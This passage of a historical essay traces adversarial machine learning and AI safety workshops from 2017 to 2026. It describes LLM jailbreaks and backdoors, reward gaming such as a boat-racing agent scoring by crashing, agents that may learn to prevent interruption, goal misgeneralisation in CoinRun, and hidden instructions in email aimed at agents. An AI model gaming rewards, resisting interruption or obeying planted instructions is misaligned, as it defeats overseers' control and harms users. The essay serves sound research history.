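The Lp ball fits the first row best, but still poorly. Moving an image by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large change in any Lp distance. Papers often used altered stop signs as a motivating example, but someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind obvious cropping.

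Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading adversarially trained digit classifier, which nobody had broken inside its L-infinity ball. They reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only background pixels, which left the digit readable. Drawing random lines across the image also produced an error, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

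Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in a section under his own name. He wrote that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. In one example in the paper, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1 per cent of the inputs. By the same calculation, Wong and Kolter's certified digit classifier is the better choice once about 1 per cent of inputs come from an attacker using projected gradient descent. The test set attack is therefore a weaker objection to a defence that loses little accuracy on ordinary inputs, provided that real attackers keep their changes within the size limit the defence assumes.

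In 2020 the organisers of the ICLR workshop *Towards Trustworthy ML* included the criticism in their call for papers, which listed five problems, starting with robustness beyond Lp balls. They suggested studying real systems such as malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants, whose specific features might make them easier to defend. They also proposed "stateful" defences, which use information beyond the current input, and models that fail gracefully, for instance by outputting "cat or dog" when uncertain.

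The other three problems were further from image classification. The organisers asked for learning methods designed for privacy from the start, rather than existing methods with privacy added. They also wanted ways for outsiders to make a system fairer when its owner has no interest in doing so. Finally, they asked for "friendly" uses of attacks, to protect people from harmful systems.

The accepted papers only partly followed this lead. Several still dealt with certified or adversarially trained image classifiers, and one extended certification to Lp balls of different shapes. But Kolter's invited talk was called "Beyond 'provable' robustness".

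### The case for a simple problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors on an earlier paper intended the Lp ball as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate, not as a model of real attackers, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. There are also reasons to study it that are unrelated to security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a separate measure of progress in machine learning, because tiny changes to an input that barely affect people can reduce an otherwise superhuman model to guessing.

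The best argument for the norm ball is that it permits proofs. Researchers can use attacks and certificates to bound a model's worst-case error from below and above, as in Wong and Kolter's results, only after defining the set of permitted changes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, call such limits on the attacker "tractable but incomplete".

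The hope that solutions would carry over has held up less well. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, concluded that the best methods only optimised the Lp measure and did not seem to protect against other threats. The Lp ball is a useful minimum test, because a model that fails inside it is not robust in general. But someone defending a spam or copyright filter has little reason to wait for researchers to achieve robustness inside the ball first.

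### Attacks as protection

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), a paper at the ICLR 2020 workshop, questioned the assumption that the attacker is in the wrong. Albert, Penney and colleagues pointed out that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops one also stops the other. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had announced a programme to make machine learning safe and "incapable of being deceived", and they asked whom the technology was supposed to be safe from.

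They gave examples of attacks that could serve the public. Membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in a model's training data, could help someone find out whether a face recognition company had used their photograph and whether they could sue. Photographers could alter pictures of a protest so that software would not recognise the people in them. Extracting information from a lender's secret model might be one of the few ways to discover that it uses race or gender.

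Better defences could also lead to more intrusive surveillance. In Albert and colleagues' scenario, protesters wear masks and the state adopts software that can recognise masked faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to specially printed glasses, until the state abandons facial recognition and identifies people by their irises or their walk. The scenario is hypothetical, but the techniques in it all came from published research. Albert and colleagues recommended that companies check their customers' human rights records and refuse to help make systems harder for protesters to evade. They borrowed these ideas from work on the commercial spyware industry, and admitted that voluntary measures had done little to stop abuses there.

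ICML's 2021 workshop was titled *A Blessing in Disguise: The Prospects and Perils of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, two of the politics paper's authors, contributed further work with Maggie Delano and Bogdan Kulynych. Many of the invited speakers, such as Aleksander Madry and Nicholas Carlini, were better known for research on attacks and defences.

### Later venues

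Eric Wong, who helped organise the 2021 workshop, also helped organise ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), known as AdvML-Frontiers. Its organisers presented adversarial methods as a way to improve models, including their fairness and explainability, and listed "adversarial ML for good" among the topics. This was a milder idea than the one in the 2020 call, because using attacks to help a hospital's model is very different from using them against a system whose owner would object. The organisers also kept a track for two-page "blue sky" ideas, which did not need the usual results.

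AdvML-Frontiers soon moved towards language models. The 2023 programme at ICML included a talk on images that "jailbreak" a language model, getting it to produce content its safeguards should block. The NeurIPS edition, *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), focused on large models that handle both images and text.

Security researchers also gained a full conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It first met in 2023, co-chaired by Nicolas Papernot, who had chaired the 2020 workshop. The fourth edition was in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). The call for papers that IEEE circulated covered attacks, defences, verification, privacy and fairness, much the same topics as the 2019 and 2020 workshops.

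A SaTML competition addressed the problem that Gu and colleagues raised in 2017, which was still open. ACL's *Call for Participation* invited teams to remove backdoors from language models that others had trained, without harming the models' normal performance.

### Language models and the old dispute

Carlini and Florian Tramèr helped to organise the ICLR workshop that urged researchers to move beyond the "toy" problem. Five years later they co-wrote a pessimistic review of the work that followed, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025; revised for ICML 2026). It argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

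They trace much of the difficulty to the loss of the norm ball, the limit on how far an attacker could change a picture. Researchers needed that limit because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has not fooled a classifier. A language model should refuse to give dangerous instructions whatever the prompt, so any prompt can count as an attack. Some attackers can also retrain the model. But "harmful" has no formal definition, and some apparent successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the attacker supplied.

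The search for attacks also became less reliable. An attacker can adjust pixel values gradually along the gradient, but has to change text by a whole word or word fragment at a time. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods. Researchers often use another language model to judge the results, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Companies may also change their models without notice, which makes the experiment impossible to repeat.

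Backdoors became more complicated too. Gu and colleagues only had to check whether a stop sign received the wrong label, but a trigger in a language model might set off a broad pattern of behaviour, such as spreading misinformation, which is much harder to measure.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis. They point out that an attacker with no limits should always beat an undefended image classifier, which gives researchers a simple check on whether their attack works. Automated attacks on undefended language models often failed, so researchers could not rely on that check. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one type of harm at a time, on openly available models, with shared leaderboards.

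Both papers give stronger evidence that progress is hard to measure than that there has been no progress. They also complicate the 2018 criticism by Gilmer and colleagues, who wanted researchers to study realistic threats. Jailbreaks are such a threat, because the attackers exist and have no need to hide their changes, but studying jailbreaks has meant giving up most of the precision that the Lp ball provided. Schwinn and colleagues' narrower tests would restore some of that precision, though a model that passed them could still fail against an attack they didn't cover.

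## The workshops that joined robustness to AI safety

The security workshops dealt mostly with attacks by outsiders. AI safety researchers also study systems that do harm when nobody is attacking them, for example because their designers gave them the wrong goal. In 2019 a workshop at ICLR covered both subjects.

### Safe Machine Learning, 2019

The organisers of Safe Machine Learning wanted to bring together people working on near-term safety, meaning faults in existing systems, and on long-term safety, meaning faults that may get worse in more advanced ones. As they explained in ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, algorithms often pursue objectives that differ from what people want, and better algorithms may find cleverer ways of doing so. They borrowed a three-part division of the field from a 2018 blog post by Ortega and colleagues:

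| Area | Task | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define what the system is for | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness |
| Robustness | Design it to withstand disturbance | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration |
| Assurance | Monitor and control what it does | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility |

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Interruptibility concerns agents that get less reward when someone stops them, and so may learn to prevent interruptions.

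Each area had one invited and one contributed talk. David Krueger spoke on specification and described agents that change their surroundings to make their own task easier. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, gave the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early because the answer is then easier to guess. In the robustness session, Avraham Ruderman spoke about agents that do well on average but fail in particular environments. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for the settings in which agents did worst, and some agents could not find the goal even in simple mazes. The 2017 competition had shown the same gap between average and worst-case scores.

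About 100 people attended. Half of the submissions on near-term safety were about adversarial examples, which skewed the programme. Krakovna counted 35 accepted papers, of which 14 were on adversarial examples, five on long-term safety and five on interpretability. The other 11 covered safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. Researchers from both adversarial machine learning and long-term safety probably reviewed submissions, since the workshop's website lists Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow alongside Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Jan Leike of DeepMind, apparently as reviewers.

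### Goodfellow's case for models that keep changing

Goodfellow gave the invited talk on robustness, arguing for "dynamic" defences and for threat models beyond small changes to an image. He had made the case for dynamic defences in detail two months earlier, in *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019). Adversarial examples violate the usual assumption that test inputs come from the same source as the training data. An attacker can also violate the assumption that inputs are independent of one another. To do so, the attacker extends the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues described, finding an ordinary input that fools the model and then sending it repeatedly.

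If the model's ordinary error rate is r and the attacker may submit m inputs, the error rate under this attack is roughly

(m − 1/r) / m

With an error rate of r = 0.02 and m = 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and can then repeat it for nearly all the remaining 9,950. To limit the attacker's success rate to 5 per cent, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about 0.0001. Goodfellow doubted that this was possible on many tasks, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier. Adversarial training and certified defences do not help, because they produce a fixed model that repeats its mistakes. A model that answers at random from fixed probabilities does little better. If it gives a wrong label more than half the time on even one input, the attacker can keep submitting that input and succeed just as often.

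How much this matters depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest with each try, but someone with a fake video can upload many versions from anonymous accounts until one passes the detector, then spread that one widely.

Goodfellow concluded that models would have to keep changing after release, so that attackers could not keep exploiting a known mistake. He acknowledged that developers have good reason to freeze their models, since further training can ruin a model and nobody knew how to check in advance that it would not. Such a dynamic defence would therefore make assurance, the workshop's third area, harder.

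### Reward gaming as an adversarial example

A panel at the workshop discussed what researchers working on near-term and long-term problems could offer each other. The panellists' main answer was interpretability, which they thought useful for every safety problem. They also suggested that work on adversarial examples could help with reward gaming (also called reward hacking).

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each situation, and the agent learns to raise its score. When designers cannot write down what they want, they may train a network, R̂, to predict how people would score a situation. The attacker and the agent then face similar problems:

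attacker: maximise J(x′, y) over all x′ in the Lp ball

agent: maximise R̂(s) over all situations s that it can bring about

An attacker searching for adversarial examples and an agent searching for high reward both tend to find inputs where a trained network is wrong. The agent doesn't need to be hostile, because ordinary training favours whatever earns a high score, even if the score is undeserved. A reward network that resisted adversarial examples should therefore be harder to exploit.

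The panel also heard a warning that a remedy for a near-term problem may be too narrow to help with long-term ones. One possible reason is that, in the two formulas, the attacker has to stay inside the ball, while the agent can go anywhere its abilities allow. A proof that covers small changes to familiar inputs therefore offers little protection against such an agent.

Some cases of reward gaming don't involve a mistake by a network. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The game added up the points correctly, but the points were a poor measure of racing, and making a reward function robust does not fix that problem.

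Ryan Carey's paper at the workshop instead made the agent optimise less hard. A "quantilising" agent chooses at random from the best few of the actions that a trusted baseline, such as a human player, might take, rather than taking the action with the highest predicted reward. Carey altered several standard test environments so that the reward the agent observed differed from the true one. According to Krakovna, the quantilising agent earned more true reward than either an ordinary agent or one trained to imitate.

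### The uncertainty workshops, 2019 to 2021

The organisers of ICML's three Uncertainty and Robustness workshops came at failure from statistics. They wanted a model's confidence to fall when it was likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

A model is overconfident if it is 90 per cent confident in its label for each of 1,000 pictures but labels only 700 correctly. Developers can often correct this on familiar data, but the correction may fail on new kinds of data.

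A second topic was how to detect unfamiliar inputs, so that a system can refuse to answer or call for help. The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest class probability falls below some threshold. It fails on the organisers' own example, the digit classifier that is highly confident about a picture of a cat. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that detectors for large images still could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise.

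The organisers of ICML's uncertainty and robustness workshops treated attackers as one of several causes of distribution shift. In 2019, they asked for work on "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions" for *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning*. In 2020, for the *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, they listed adversarial changes alongside changes of time, place, hardware and image quality. ICML lists more than 100 posters for the 2021 edition, and fewer than ten have titles about attacks or adversarial robustness, a much smaller share than at Safe Machine Learning. One contributed talk combined adversarial robustness with the detection of unfamiliar inputs by presenting a provably robust detector.

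The organisers' stated safety concerns were mostly near-term, and their usual examples were self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The strongest link to the ICLR workshop is Silvia Chiappa, who helped organise both Safe Machine Learning and the 2021 uncertainty workshop.

### A poster about the wrong goal

One of the 2021 posters, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, was an early version of the first experimental study of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. They called this an "objective robustness failure". The full paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), has a nearly identical abstract and a footnote confirming the change of name.

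The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved it elsewhere, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent unable to see it would have.

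Langosco and colleagues classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average. τ is the agent's sequence of states and actions. The left side is its probability if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the agent is following a rule with no goal. An agent that walks into walls fails this test, and one that runs skilfully past the coin passes it. The researchers thought the second kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can do more harm.

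Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A later study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout it. Both remedies depended on knowing which two things to separate. In another test, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had never shown whether colour or shape mattered, and designers of a more complex system may not notice a similar ambiguity in their own training.

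### A second "first attempt", and who paid

The Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR 2019 tried to bring the security and safety communities together. Its organisers named security and value alignment among the fields they wanted to combine, and its programme included both. Two years later, the organisers of ICLR's workshop on security and safety wrote that it would make the "first attempts towards bridging the gap" between the two communities. The two workshops had no organisers in common, which may help to explain the oversight.

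The 2021 organisers may have had a narrower idea of safety, since their example was that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. Even so, their workshop focused more on security than the earlier one. They invited work on "futuristic concerns about AI safety" in the *Call for Papers*, but about 40 of the 50 papers, judging by their titles, were about attacks, poisoning, privacy or defences. Four were about reinforcement learning agents that behave safely or morally. Hendrycks wrote one of the four with two of the organisers, Bo Li and Dawn Song. Another paper, by Dequan Wang, David Wagner and Trevor Darrell, proposed dynamic defences, which were Goodfellow's theme in 2019, though the similar topic is the only evident connection.

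The workshops' funding links them more clearly to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored the 2016 forerunner, made grants for three of them and classed all three grants as work on potential risks from advanced AI. It gave Stanford $6,771 for the 2017 security workshop, a figure it revised in June 2020. It gave ICLR $3,500 for best-paper awards at the 2020 workshop and $3,000 for the 2021 workshop. The 2021 grant paid for a $1,000 prize, a $500 honourable mention (which went to RobustBench) and some free registrations.

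Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning more fully when it gave Stanford $100,000 for research by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr, both organisers of the 2019 security workshop. Security research tests how models behave in the worst case, which the funder saw as a promising way to ensure that they do the right thing in general. It expected excellent security research to be "very important for AI safety", and described the gift as a "small nudge" to the field. The three workshop grants were smaller, at $13,271 in total. They are good evidence of what the funder hoped for, but provide little evidence of whether the organisers or authors shared its concerns.

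### From "Unsolved Problems" to a workshop on existential risk

In September 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues set out a research agenda that combined the themes of all these workshops. It has four parts:

- Robustness covers attackers and rare, extreme events.
- Monitoring includes calibration, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and the search for backdoors.
- Alignment is about giving systems goals that reflect human values, which are hard to specify.
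- Systemic safety means using machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, for example through better cyber defence.

The first three closely resemble the 2019 workshop's categories of robustness, assurance and specification. This may be a coincidence, because Hendrycks and colleagues credit several earlier agendas but do not cite the blog post that the workshop took its categories from.

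The personal connections are much stronger. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Steinhardt, had organised security workshops, and Hendrycks had organised uncertainty workshops. The acknowledgements include Jonathan Uesato, an organiser of Safe Machine Learning, as well as Tramèr and Thomas Dietterich. An Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Hendrycks. In a later talk, *ML Safety*, Hendrycks, by then director of the Center for AI Safety, named Song and Steinhardt as his doctoral advisers. Both had organised the 2017 security workshop.

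The agenda also develops ideas from the workshops. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the comparison between reward gaming and adversarial examples, and recommend regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes. They cite the CoinRun study as an example of "competent errors", and compare these to a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination. They also propose a backdoor contest in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors. The following year, NeurIPS hosted a contest on detecting backdoors, the Trojan Detection Challenge.

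NeurIPS held an ML Safety Workshop in December 2022. Its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, uses the agenda's four headings and refers readers to the agenda for an overview. The events also had people in common, as the speakers in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) included Sharon Li, from the uncertainty workshops, and Bo Li.

The organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks", or existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This claim is more plausible than the one from 2021. The Safe Machine Learning workshop had included long-term safety, but its organisers wrote only of problems that more advanced systems might make worse.

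They also offered $100,000 in prizes, more than seven times the total of Open Philanthropy's three workshop grants. Half was for the best papers, and half was for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. Entrants for the second half had to engage with existing arguments about that risk. Such a prize gives authors a reason to write about existential risk even if it didn't motivate their research, so these papers are a poor guide to how many researchers shared the concern.

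### Safety and security in 2026

By 2026, many people proposing workshops had turned to agents, AI systems that use software and other tools to carry out tasks. ICML received 247 proposals and accepted 44. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that at least 60 of the proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops. None of the 146 workshops accepted by the two conferences has the word "adversarial" in its title.

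Later workshops have covered similar topics under other names. NeurIPS chose one on the foundations of language model security, and ICML chose one on uncertainty in agentic systems. ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026) mentioned robustness benchmarks and adversarial evaluation as earlier ways of studying reliability. It described agents as a harder case because an agent may take hundreds of steps that depend on one another. The similarity in topic does not show that these workshops grew out of the older ones.

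*Agents in the Wild* more plausibly descends from the earlier workshops. The organisers of its first edition, at ICLR in April 2026, combined safety and security because agents act on their own and can take irreversible actions. Dawn Song was one of them, and Xinyun Chen helped organise the second edition, at ICML in July. Both had organised ICLR's 2021 workshop on security and safety, as had Bo Li, who was on the April edition's panel, *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents*.

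The call for papers for ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026) lists "agentic safety and alignment" first and "agent security, privacy, and robustness" second. An agent with access to someone's email raises both concerns, since it could do damage if an attacker hid instructions in a message or if it misunderstood its task. The workshop's first edition received 235 submissions, and its organisers expected more than 800 people, about eight times the attendance at Safe Machine Learning.

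As of early December 2026, the third edition had not yet taken place. It is on the NeurIPS programme in Sydney, where workshops run on 11 and 12 December. In NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, the organisers call the risks "no longer hypothetical" and plan to include policy researchers as well as AI and security specialists.
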